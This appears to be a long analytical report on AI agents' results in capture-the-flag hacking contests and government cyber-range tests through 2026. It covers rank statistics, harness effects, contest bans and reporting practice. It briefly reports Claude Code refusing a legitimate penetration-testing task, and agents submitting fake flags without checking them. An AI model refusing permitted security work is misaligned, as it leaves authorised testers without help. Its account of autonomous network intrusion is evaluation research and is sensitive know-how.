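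Easy-to-medium contests changed first. At BSidesSF in 2025, only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams did, and every challenge had at least 25 solves. Include Security says the challenges were not much easier than in 2025, and that agents solved difficult binary-exploitation tasks that would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier.

Include Security found in spring 2026 that AI still couldn't solve most challenges by itself at the hardest contests, including hxp and DEF CON, although it could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges as early as December 2025. Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, said agents struggled with puzzles that depend on guessing what the author had in mind, and with the internals of poorly documented software, especially where the documentation contradicts the code. They said challenges that involve attacking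 symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one secret key, also remained harder for agents because players have published fewer solutions.

The DEF CON qualifier in May 2026 allowed teams to use AI as long as people led the work. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes two challenges from the point of view of a joint Brazilian team, which had about 73 participants and came 28th of 686.

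In the first, "night-owl", the team had a 20-second radio recording from a fictional system for answering classroom quizzes. The team correctly extracted 68 short tones, then looked for student IDs and answers in them, because a real system would need both. When the human members ran out of ideas, agents tried many ways to decode the tones and found no readable text. Another team's solution later showed that each tone stood for a single character, and that removing everything except lowercase letters and underscores revealed the flag. The agents had been working from the team's wrong assumption, so this failure doesn't show that they would have failed alone. The team thought night-owl was a poor challenge.

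The team did solve the other one, "rfc1149a", with a mixture of human and AI work. The challenge consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with network data, which dozens of people could help type out. The part containing an administrator's login cookie was missing, but one player realised that the packet's checksum, a number calculated from all of its contents, limited what the missing characters could be. The calculation also needed the exact time in a missing header. Two players tried the wrong time before another asked an agent to work it out from the other packets, and its answer led to the flag.

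Two months later, KAIST's autonomous system came 18th of 21 in the Codegate final. This suggests that the best human teams, using their own AI tools, were still ahead on hard sets of challenges in July. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after all of these contests.

### Test ranges at the end of 2026

The most recent evidence comes from tests that don't compare AI with human competitors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

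The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete many connected steps. One called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A long chain is hard to finish even when each step is fairly easy. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and the model had one try at each, it would need a 96% success rate per step to finish three times in ten.

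A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Under the same simplified model, that would be a 98% success rate per step. This version also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI's models then improved quickly too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), leaving 140 unsolved.

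The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy to be much harder than earlier ranges. Unlike those ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and it followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network. The institute spent five months designing and building it with the security company SpecterOps.

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had broken into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

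| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

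The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so people using the public versions might not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A defended network could still stop them. The lack of defenders matters less for a comparison with CTFs, since Jeopardy challenges don't have defenders either. Finding a route through a network where nobody had planted one is also closer to the hardest CTF challenges than to the puzzles at AI vs. Humans. Zero Energy doesn't rank the models against human teams, so it can't show where GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished at PlaidCTF or in the Codegate final.

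## What was entered as an AI team

A contest scoreboard shows only a team name, whereas the AI Security Institute names the model and describes how the test ran when it publishes a result. The team may be a person pasting challenges into a chatbot, or many copies of an agent that a company spent months building. A rank therefore reflects the combination of the model, the harness, the budget and the people who ran the system.

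Entries at AI vs. Humans took very different amounts of preparation. According to Petrov and Volkov, CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness. The developer of imperturbable spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts for two existing agents, EnIGMA and Claude Code. Palisade's best entry was off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt about solving CTF challenges. All three solved the same 19 challenges, and the off-the-shelf agent finished one place behind CAI. The challenges were too easy to show how much the 500 hours had improved CAI. A week later, at Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code entry solved five.

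### The same agent with the wrong tools

The Claude Code entry dropped partly because it lacked tools. Palisade had not built its harness for the remote machines that most Cyber Apocalypse challenges required, so the entry's failures on those challenges are very little evidence of what the model can do. CAI almost certainly solved some of the remote challenges, because it solved 20 challenges in three hours and only about 21 of the 62 were offline.

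Claude's 297th-place finish at picoCTF also reflects its slow early progress, when it worked through a chat window without the tools in Kali Linux. It might have finished higher if it had had those tools from the start.

Harnesses can also fail in ways that no human team would. At the regional network-defence contest, one server played a text animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. Anthropic reports that the drawings of fish filled Claude's working memory. The harness then summarised the session for a new copy of Claude, which no longer had the goal of logging in.

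The clearest comparison of harnesses against people comes from penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses in a real system. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set ten professionals and several agents to work on a university network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each participant on the difficulty and severity of the weaknesses it found. OpenAI's GPT-5 took part in three harnesses that produced findings:

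| Harness running GPT-5 | Score | Place out of 15 | Professionals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, the researchers' own | 53.2 | 7th | 5 of 10 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 38.6 | 11th | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent, the agent from *Cybench* | 19.4 | 15th | 0 of 10 |

Part of the difference was how long each system kept working. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours that counted. Claude Code refused the task, although the same model did not refuse when ARTEMIS used it.

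On the CTF challenges in *Cybench*, however, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They expected little gain, because ARTEMIS mainly helps with planning long tasks across many machines. For a short, self-contained challenge, a simple harness may be enough if it has the right tools.

### People, copies and retries

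Petrov and Volkov describe the agents at AI vs. Humans as fully autonomous, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who developed CAI, describe their own entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. A scoreboard can't show how much that supervision contributed.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that did collect this information. Teams at a 2025 CSAW event had ten days to solve 16 challenges with the help of language models. They had to submit their chat logs or their agent's record of its steps, and a correct flag without that evidence earned no credit.

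| How the team worked | Teams | Average solves | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steering a model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| A mixture of the two | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The mixed teams did best on average, but there were only three of them. Teams also chose their own approach, so the more skilled teams may have been the ones that built agents. The best team in the first group solved more challenges than either autonomous agent.

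Some "AI teams" need hardly any preparation. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered three contests by pasting challenges into ChatGPT with a short prompt, or by using Codex. When a solution from ChatGPT failed, they gave it the error message and it corrected the mistake. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams (top 6.8%) at ASIS CTF, which was one of the most heavily weighted contests of the year. It came 49th of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 at snakeCTF. It solved only ten challenges across the three contests, so three or four flags per contest were enough, on average, for roughly the top 10%.

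A larger budget pays for more copies of an agent and more attempts at each challenge. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, three attempts give it a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to 30 attempts on some challenges and did not report the cost. With 30 attempts, even a 10% chance per attempt becomes 96%. Retries are legitimate, since human teams can try again too, but they make the result depend partly on the budget.

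An entry can also change while its name stays the same. CAI's record over the year covers more than one agent, because its developers upgraded it in the week between AI vs. Humans and Cyber Apocalypse, and again before NeuroGrid. In their tests that spring, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model. By December, they were crediting CAI's results to a system built around their own model, alias1.

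### Twelve combinations at a campus contest

Tang and colleagues, from the university William & Mary and from IBM, tested models and harnesses separately. They hosted a 24-hour contest on campus with 17 new challenges, then gave the same challenges to four harnesses, each running three of Anthropic's models. One harness was a proprietary agent from a leading team at NeuroGrid. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000. These are the scores that follow from the published solve counts:

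| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 4,900 | 4,300 | 1,100 |
| Claude Code | 4,600 | 3,500 | 1,100 |
| NYU agent | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| *Cybench* agent | 900 | 600 | 300 |

(An appendix gives 4,300 as the NYU agent's best score, but its solves add up to 3,000.)

The best combination would have come second among the human teams. The published solve rates fit a field of 43 teams, so second place is about the top 5%. The worst combination solved one easy challenge. The human field was not especially strong. All 41 players who joined the study were students, and 17 of them had never played in a CTF.

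In Tang and colleagues' results, the harness seems to matter as much as the model, although they conclude that the model is the main limit on performance. Averaged over the four harnesses, the success rate ranged from 15% with Haiku to 49% with Sonnet. Averaged over the three models, it ranged from 12% with the *Cybench* agent to 49% with the proprietary agent. The two weaker harnesses relied on special-purpose tools, and one of them could not exchange messages back and forth with a server when a challenge required it. The two stronger ones could type commands directly and install whatever they needed.

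The conditions were generous to the agents. Each had up to three attempts per challenge, with a larger budget each time, and the Claude Code scores come from the best of six prompts. The proprietary agent's best run cost about $95. With Opus, the same agent cost about $420 and scored lower. Claude Code came within one easy challenge of the $95 run for about $57, not counting the cost of the other five prompts.

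A little human help made more difference than any of this. The proprietary agent's developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and guided it to solve two of them, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. One was a program with a graphical password window, which the agent could not open because its machine had no display. It had used up its budget trying to fix that. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a word list that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the program. The higher score came from a second try at challenges the agent was known to have failed, so it isn't directly comparable with the human scores.

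The study also tests the assumption that people and agents find the same challenges hard. Often they didn't:

| Challenge | Human teams that solved it | Agent combinations that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography 1 | 63% | 33% |
| Cryptography 2 | 51% | 75% |
| Cryptography 3 | 26% | 42% |
| Reverse engineering 2 | 35% | 25% |
| Web 2 | 5% | 33% |
| Miscellaneous 3 | 44% | 92% |

Of the three cryptography challenges, the easiest for people was the hardest for agents. Replacing one challenge with another that is equally hard for people could therefore change an agent's rank.

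The differences between whole categories are less clear. Tang and colleagues report that people did better in reverse engineering by 10.47 percentage points, but that figure is the sum of the gaps on three challenges, which averaged 3.5 points. The 12 combinations also use just three models, all from one company, so other agents might find different challenges hard.

### The best of several entries

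Palisade's headlines report only the best AI entry at each contest. The best of several entries usually ranks well even if the entries are no better than the other teams.

Suppose that *k* entries are a random sample of the field. Picture the scoreboard as a line from 0% (first place) to 100% (last). The *k* entries cut the line into *k* + 1 gaps, and no gap is longer than another on average. The best entry is therefore, on average, at

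100% ÷ (*k* + 1).

On average, the best of seven randomly chosen active teams would finish in the top 12.5%, and the best of four in the top 20%. The best AI entries finished in the top 12.7% and 21.5% of active teams, so the headline ranks alone give no reason to think that the AI entries were better than a random selection of active teams.

The other ranks contain more information. This table compares every AI entry's percentile among active teams with the average for random entries:

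| AI entry | AI vs. Humans, random | AI vs. Humans, actual | Cyber Apocalypse, random | Cyber Apocalypse, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 12.5 | 12.7 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 2nd | 25.0 | 13.3 | 40 | 62.5 |
| 3rd | 37.5 | 19.0 | 60 | 73.9 |
| 4th | 50.0 | 20.9 | 80 | 80.1 |
| 5th | 62.5 | 21.5 | – | – |
| 6th | 75.0 | 41.1 | – | – |
| 7th | 87.5 | 41.8 | – | – |

At AI vs. Humans, all seven AI entries, including those that made no headlines, finished in the top 42%. Seven teams chosen at random would all do that about 0.2% of the time (0.418⁷), so the AI entries as a group were clearly better than the typical active team.

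At Cyber Apocalypse, the three entries behind CAI finished at 62%, 74% and 80%. Among four randomly chosen teams, the second-best would finish at 62.5% or worse about 15% of the time, so these four results don't show that the AI entries were better or worse than active teams in general.

Both calculations treat the entries as independent, which they were not. At least three of the seven at AI vs. Humans probably used Claude. If the seven were equivalent to only three independent entries, the 0.2% would become 7%. At Cyber Apocalypse, Palisade ran all three of the lower entries, so the same fault in its harness may largely explain those ranks.

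The correction for picking the best entry applies only when someone picks it after seeing the results. CAI had already won the AI prize at the first contest, so a reader could have picked it before the second. Its finish in the top 21.5% of active teams there can therefore be read as one agent's result without that correction. A random active team would do as well about one time in five.

### What a rank says about the model

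For Palisade's purpose, it made sense to look at the best entry. Petrov and Volkov wanted to find out how much different developers could get out of current models, and an average would have hidden the best answer. The reasoning rests on a simple inequality:

score in the contest ≤ best score the model could reach with ideal elicitation.

If an agent solves 19 of 20 challenges, its model can solve at least those 19, but a score of 5 out of 62 doesn't show whether the model could solve the other 57 with a better harness. A high rank is therefore good evidence of a model's ability, while a low rank may only be evidence of a poor harness.

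Earlier evaluators have mistaken low scores for the limits of what a model can do. Petrov and Volkov cite Meta's CyberSecEval 2, which reported success rates of 5% on one kind of memory attack and 24% on a more advanced kind. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a similar gap on a test of software repair, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

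The choice of harness may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But high scores leave less room for differences. On another coding test, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

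Harnesses with similar success rates can differ in efficiency. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that success rates differed by at most eight percentage points across three harnesses, but the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed 40-fold. In a contest that breaks ties by speed, a team using the less efficient harness could rank many places lower with the same flags.

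Every AI team at AI vs. Humans missed the same challenge. Because the teams used different harnesses, this shared failure is better evidence of a limit in the models of March 2025 than any one agent's failure would be.

A high rank also reflects the work of everyone who contributed to it. In the campus study, the proprietary agent scored 4,900 points alone and 5,700 with an experienced person guiding it.

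### Which results reach the public

The AI entries were not a representative sample of the agents that existed at the time, because companies chose whether to enter. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build AI for hacking to AI vs. Humans, expecting them to want to advertise that they had beaten some percentage of humans. None accepted. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies didn't need public proof, or preferred other kinds, such as high rankings in programmes that pay for reports of real security flaws. The one startup that took part, CAI's developer, had approached Palisade on its own initiative.

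Choosing which result to report after seeing them all can make ordinary performance look good. The formula for the best of several entries also applies to one team that enters several contests. If an average team's place in each contest were pure luck, and it entered nine contests and reported only its best result, that result would on average be a top-10% finish.

Companies can also choose a different measure for each contest. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), a later paper about CAI, lists CAI's results at five contests. For AI vs. Humans, it gives CAI's rank among AI teams only, first. For Cyber Apocalypse, it gives "#22 peak" and omits the final rank, 859th. For Dragos, it gives CAI's final rank, sixth, although CAI had briefly led.

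Palisade published React&Plan's 3,199th place at Cyber Apocalypse, and Anthropic published Claude's two scores of zero. If it had left out the zeros, Anthropic could have reported top-25% finishes in three of five contests instead of three of seven.

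## Human teams that use AI themselves

A percentile rank compares an AI team with the other entrants, so ranks from different years are comparable only if those entrants stay roughly the same. Once human teams run agents too, an AI team can improve a great deal and keep the same rank.

Suppose that in 2025 an agent enters a contest with 500 active teams and solves 20 of 30 challenges. A year later, a better agent solves 26 of 30 equally hard challenges, but by then many human teams have their own agents.

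| Agent | Opponents | Solves | Place | Top x% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 agent | 2025 teams | 20 | 50th | 10 |
| 2026 agent | 2026 teams | 26 | 50th | 10 |
| 2025 agent | 2026 teams | 20 | 200th | 40 |
| 2026 agent | 2025 teams | 26 | 10th | 2 |

Only the first two rows would appear in published results, and they suggest no progress at all.

Something similar happened at BSidesSF, where the player who wrote Include Security's account came 5th playing alone in 2025 and estimates that the same approach without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. The top ten teams in 2026 had automated the whole process, while the player's skill had presumably not declined. The winners ran several models at once, with another model passing discoveries between them, much like the system Orange and Wu entered at BearcatCTF as an AI team.

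In 2025, almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open, but it could solve only the easy challenges.

### Six years of picoCTF

The longest record of this change comes from picoCTF, the Carnegie Mellon University contest in which Claude came 297th in 2025. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the university's logs to compare the contests from 2021 to 2026. It looks closely at the teams ranked 6th to 50th, which are serious competitors just below the very best.

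| Year | Hard challenges solved by ranks 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Teams finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The contest lasted 14 days until 2024 and 10 days after that. The 2022 point gap isn't directly comparable with the others because that year had more challenges.

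Until 2025, the solve rate in this group rose and fell without a clear trend. In 2026, every team in the group solved every hard challenge, and the top 50 finished with the same score. Only speed determined their order, as it did among the tied teams at AI vs. Humans. A team that missed a single challenge could not finish above 51st.

Weaker players improved too. Across the field, the solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to above 18%. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. Among US middle and high school teams, the share rose from about one in five to half in one year.

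The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. This figure depends only on the fastest team for each challenge, so a few well-automated teams could have caused the drop. The rise in the solve rate across all teams is better evidence that the change was widespread.

Kearns and colleagues also count far fewer teams, with 2,978 in 2026 compared with the 10,460 Anthropic counted in 2025. Either far fewer teams entered or the two counts follow different rules. By these counts, 297th place is in the top 2.8% in 2025 and the top 10% in 2026.

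#### Returning players

Among players who came back for a second contest before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those whose second contest fell after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later group relied on AI and learned less as a result.

The comparison uses percentiles, so it has the same weakness as an AI team's rank. A returning player who has learned a lot can still drop in percentile if the newcomers are much better than the previous year's. Kearns and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gap but argue that 43 percentage points is too much for stronger newcomers alone to explain. They don't show how large a gap stronger newcomers could produce.

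The two groups also differ in size and makeup. The earlier one has 800 players, all of whom played in the 2021 contest and then the unusual 2022 one, while the later one has 3,824 and probably includes more casual players. Kearns and colleagues report that the later group improved less on hard challenges too, which would be better evidence of weaker learning, but they give no figures.

#### Is AI the cause?

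Kearns and colleagues conclude that AI is the most plausible main cause, and they reject three other explanations. The first is that the challenges became easier. They say the difficulty stayed stable, and that the first solve of similar challenges once took days. This is the organisers' judgement of their own challenges, and it is somewhat at odds with their finding that the median first solve took about 40 minutes in 2025.

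There is a convincing argument against the second explanation, that someone leaked the flags. Leaks normally produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, whereas in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened, and the strongest teams all finished with full marks.

They also reject the idea that 2026 simply attracted more talented players, arguing that everyone's performance should then have risen, whereas returning players fell behind. This is their weakest argument, because an influx of talented newcomers would also push returning players down the rankings.

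The platform records what players submit but not what they run on their own computers, so nobody can say which solves involved AI or how many teams used it. There is some direct evidence of agents. The 2026 logs contain automated scans and wrong flags submitted faster than a person could manage, and some players told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on websites and submitted them unchecked. AI is still the best explanation for the overall change, especially since BSidesSF changed in the same way that spring and its players described automating their work.

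### Agents on the best company teams

In May 2026, Hack The Box ran its Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a five-day contest for company teams of up to 30 people. Hack The Box counted 93 accounts designated as AI agents across 54 teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one, as did 33 of the top 100. The last row below uses an assumed total of about 1,000 teams, because Hack The Box advertised more than 1,000.

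| Final place | Teams | With an agent account | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 25 | 17 | 68% |
| 26–100 | 75 | 16 | 21% |
| Below 100 | about 900 | 21 | about 2% |

Hack The Box warns against concluding that agents put these teams at the top. Strong teams are more likely to have the money, skills and interest to set up an agent. If 17 of the 25 best teams had each registered an agent that never solved anything, the first row would look the same. Only 46 of the 93 accounts were active, so some of these teams may have gained nothing from their agents.

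The agent accounts earned 4.6% of all the points awarded, but that total includes every team, and most teams had no agent account. If the 54 teams with agents earned 15% of all points, for example, their agents would have contributed almost a third of those teams' scores. Hack The Box doesn't publish the 54 teams' total, so we can't tell from the 4.6% how much the agents contributed to their own teams' scores.

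These figures also leave out any AI use that teams didn't declare. The rules allowed AI as a "co-pilot" for tasks such as writing scripts and summarising code, and a player who used a chatbot this way would not need an agent account. The rules put autonomous solving outside the scope of the event, and teams that relied on it could lose their prizes, so a team that submitted an agent's flags from a person's account had a good reason not to disclose the agent. The eight top-25 teams without an agent account may therefore have used a great deal of AI.

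Players' accounts of their own AI use are not very reliable. In *CTFs and AI*, an organiser's account of the French contest Ph0wn, Apvrille (2026) observes that players publicly claim to avoid AI or to use it only for side questions, even though it is on all their screens. Apvrille attributes this to self-deception more than lying, because people like to believe they did the hard part themselves.

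### How organisers responded

#### Separate scoreboards

UMassCTF (2026) let teams choose between a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one with the same challenges. The Old Fashioned division allowed chatbots for asking questions and debugging, but not agents that solve a challenge with no meaningful human involvement. It relied on honesty and had no prizes, so that teams would have little reason to cheat. Players on CTFtime praised a similar bracket at KalmarCTF for teams that used little AI. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) describes another contest with separate AI and No-AI scoreboards.

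Separate divisions for human teams that use AI and those that don't are the most useful arrangement for judging an AI team, because readers can compare it with both groups on the same challenges. The groups still differ in more than their tools, since teams choose their own division and the most competitive ones may prefer the division with prizes.

#### Declared use

At NorthSec 2026, according to Apvrille, players could report AI use when they submitted a flag. Players can lie, and even honest ones may not know what to report when AI "helped a bit". After Ph0wn, some teams reported that AI had helped and others that it had not, for every challenge. For one pair of challenges, one team reported a fully automatic solve, while three said AI had not helped at all.

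Asking for evidence works better. The CSAW event that required chat logs gave no credit for a correct flag if the log didn't show how the team had reached it. But Xi and colleagues report that its 2025 judges gave creativity 50% of the marks, solved challenges 30% and presentation 20%. A rank under those rules mostly measures creativity and presentation.

#### Bans

LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids all generative AI, including code completion. The organisers chose a total ban because everyone can understand it and because free chatbots may soon be good enough to defeat a partial one. They don't enforce it and say they trust players not to cheat. According to EPFL (2026), the Swiss university that hosts the contest, the ten teams in the on-site final all finished with different scores, from 1,843 down to 657. One organiser said the ban made differences in skill between teams visible.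 It may well have helped, but the scores of ten strong teams with eight hours and about 20 challenges might have spread out anyway.

Online bans are much harder to enforce. BYUCTF banned AI in 2026, and one of its organisers reports in *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026) that the first 21 teams on the scoreboard had all cheated and the tenth honest team was in 75th place. Some of the 65 banned teams had shared flags or used second accounts, so 65 isn't a count of teams that used AI. In most of the banned teams, only one member had broken the rules.

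RITSEC, a university contest that also banned AI that spring, disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Its organisers focused on teams at the top of the scoreboard and believe they would have found many more cheats further down.

Disqualifications on this scale change everyone else's percentile. In a field of 1,000, a team in 75th place is in the top 7.5%. If 65 teams above it are disqualified, it moves up to 10th of 935, in the top 1.1%. The remaining field still contains AI users whom nobody caught, mostly in the part of the scoreboard that organisers had no time to check. Disqualifications may also distort CTFtime's weights. One player on CTFtime pointed out that the teams banned from an April contest could not vote on it.

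#### Harder tasks

Other organisers allow AI and try to write challenges that it cannot solve. The Anti-Slop CTF, listed on CTFtime, consisted entirely of challenges meant to resist agents. Ph0wn used challenges on machines with no network connection.

Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, doubts that this can last, because a new model may solve a challenge that took months to write. Debono works for OtterSec, a security company that has set aside $100,000 for new contest formats. One stopgap, used at KalmarCTF and LakeCTF, is a steeper scoring curve, so that a single challenge only people can solve can decide the winner. Debono prefers challenges that score teams against each other, such as one in which teams reverse engineered a shooting game and wrote bots to win matches.

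Such changes can lower an agent's rank even if the agent's ability hasn't changed. Palisade's offline challenges at AI vs. Humans had the opposite effect. A percentile from either kind of scoreboard partly reflects the organisers' goals.

#### Strong teams leave

Some of the best players have responded by quitting. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of the leading team TheHackersCrew, reports that this team and many others have stopped playing, enter with far fewer people or struggle to reach the top ten. These losses may weaken the top of a field even as AI strengthens the rest. The essay also says that PlaidCTF no longer runs, so Anthropic cannot test whether a newer model would improve on Claude's score of zero there.

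Some players are less pessimistic. In Apvrille's survey after Ph0wn, about 80% of respondents had no objection to AI, and only about 10% said they didn't use it.

### Which ranks can be compared

As far as human teams' AI use is concerned, ranks from the spring of 2025 are comparable. Many human players had chatbots by then, but picoCTF's strong teams were still solving hard challenges at their usual rate in March 2025. CAI and Claude therefore competed that spring against fields that AI had not yet transformed. Differences in the number of teams counted, the opponents and the challenges still matter.

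Ranks from open contests in 2026 are not directly comparable to those results. The top 10% is harder to reach in 2026 than in an otherwise similar earlier contest. Orange's place in the top 5.5% of scoring teams at BearcatCTF may therefore be more impressive than a direct comparison with CAI's top 12.7% of active teams at AI vs. Humans suggests. But the two contests had different challenges and opponents, and nobody has published how many BearcatCTF teams used agents. KAIST's 18th place out of 21 at Codegate also doesn't show that its system was worse than the agents of 2025, since its opponents had AI too.

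Two ranks from 2026 may not be comparable either, unless the contests had similar rules and took place within a few months of each other. Human teams that use GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, will be much stronger opponents than the same teams were in the spring.

The best way to compare a 2026 agent with the fields of early 2025 is to use a division like UMassCTF's "Old Fashioned" one, where people may use chatbots but not agents. An AI team cannot enter that division, but anyone with both scoreboards can count how many Old Fashioned teams solved more challenges than the AI team did in the regular division. Points would be less reliable because score decay would run separately in each division. NeuroGrid's separate rankings allowed a similar comparison in November 2025.

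## What to report beside a percentile

Besides the final ranking, contest platforms log which challenges each team solved and when, and some also log when a player first opened each challenge. A developer who publishes a rank could also publish much of this data, which would let readers answer questions that they can't answer from the rank alone.

### Which challenges the agent solved

The most useful addition to a percentile is a list of which challenges the agent solved and which it failed. With that list, readers can rescore the entry under a different rule, leave out a category, or check whether several AI entries failed on the same challenge, as they did at AI vs. Humans.

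Xi and colleagues turn such a list into a score that doesn't depend on the other teams:

score = 100 × points for the challenges solved ÷ points for all challenges

The organisers fix the points for each challenge in advance. If every challenge is worth the same, CAI scores 95 at AI vs. Humans and 32 at Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger gap than the one between "top 5%" and "top 10%". Adding a thousand beginners to either contest would not change these scores. But the score depends heavily on the choice of challenges, so 32 on a hard set may be a better result than 95 on an easy one.

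The share of human teams that solved each challenge helps show how hard an agent's solved challenges were. Two agents may each solve ten challenges, but one may have solved a challenge that only 2% of human teams solved, while the other solved only challenges that at least half of them solved. Anyone with the full scoreboard can calculate these shares, but they need to say which teams they counted. A low share can also mean that few teams tried the challenge, perhaps because it came out late or belonged to an unpopular category. Organisers could show whether this happened by publishing how many teams opened the challenge.

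Some evaluators report the hardest level of task that a model can solve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its hacking tasks into four levels. The lowest is for "technical non-experts", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, and the highest usually requires deep security knowledge. An official can probably understand "solves most expert tasks" without knowing what a top-10% finish involves.

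Solving one hard challenge is weak evidence, though. An agent with a 5% chance on each of ten hard challenges will solve at least one of them 40% of the time. A challenge can also be easier than its label suggests. One at Dragos had its flag in the program as readable text. AISI therefore reports each model's average success rate at each level, over five or ten runs. A contest entry gets only one run, so its developer should report how many hard challenges there were, how many the agent solved, and how it solved the hardest of those.

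### Speed, cost and strong opponents

Solve times show whether an agent was still making progress when the contest ended. They are less useful for comparing agents with people, because the result depends on how you combine the times. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* reports that CAI was 938 times faster than people at forensics (7 minutes against 4.7 days) and 37% faster than elite human teams at solving contest challenges.

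The 938 comes from adding the average times for every challenge in the category, so a few slow challenges can dominate it. Suppose people need an hour for each of nine challenges and four days for a tenth, while an agent needs half an hour for each of the ten. The totals are 105 hours and 5 hours, which makes the agent 21 times faster overall, although it was only twice as fast on nine of the challenges. Listing the times for each challenge would avoid this.

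Cost matters because a larger budget buys more attempts. Developers can easily report it, but they should include failed runs and the hours people spent on the harness. A single total doesn't show how the agent would have done with more or less money. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting success at several budgets, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. About 8% of the institute's hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. If an agent's success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

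The last of these measures is a rank within a named group of strong teams, such as "ahead of 6 of the 15 entrants from last year's CTFtime top 100". The developer has to name the group before the contest, since a group picked afterwards can be chosen to give almost any result. The measure also works only if enough strong teams enter and make a real effort, which doesn't happen in many contests.

### How Palisade calculated a one-hour time horizon

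Palisade also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR, a research non-profit, had introduced the measure for software tasks. Petrov and Volkov adapted it to hacking in five steps:

1. Measure how long people took on each challenge, from first downloading its files or starting its server to submitting the flag.
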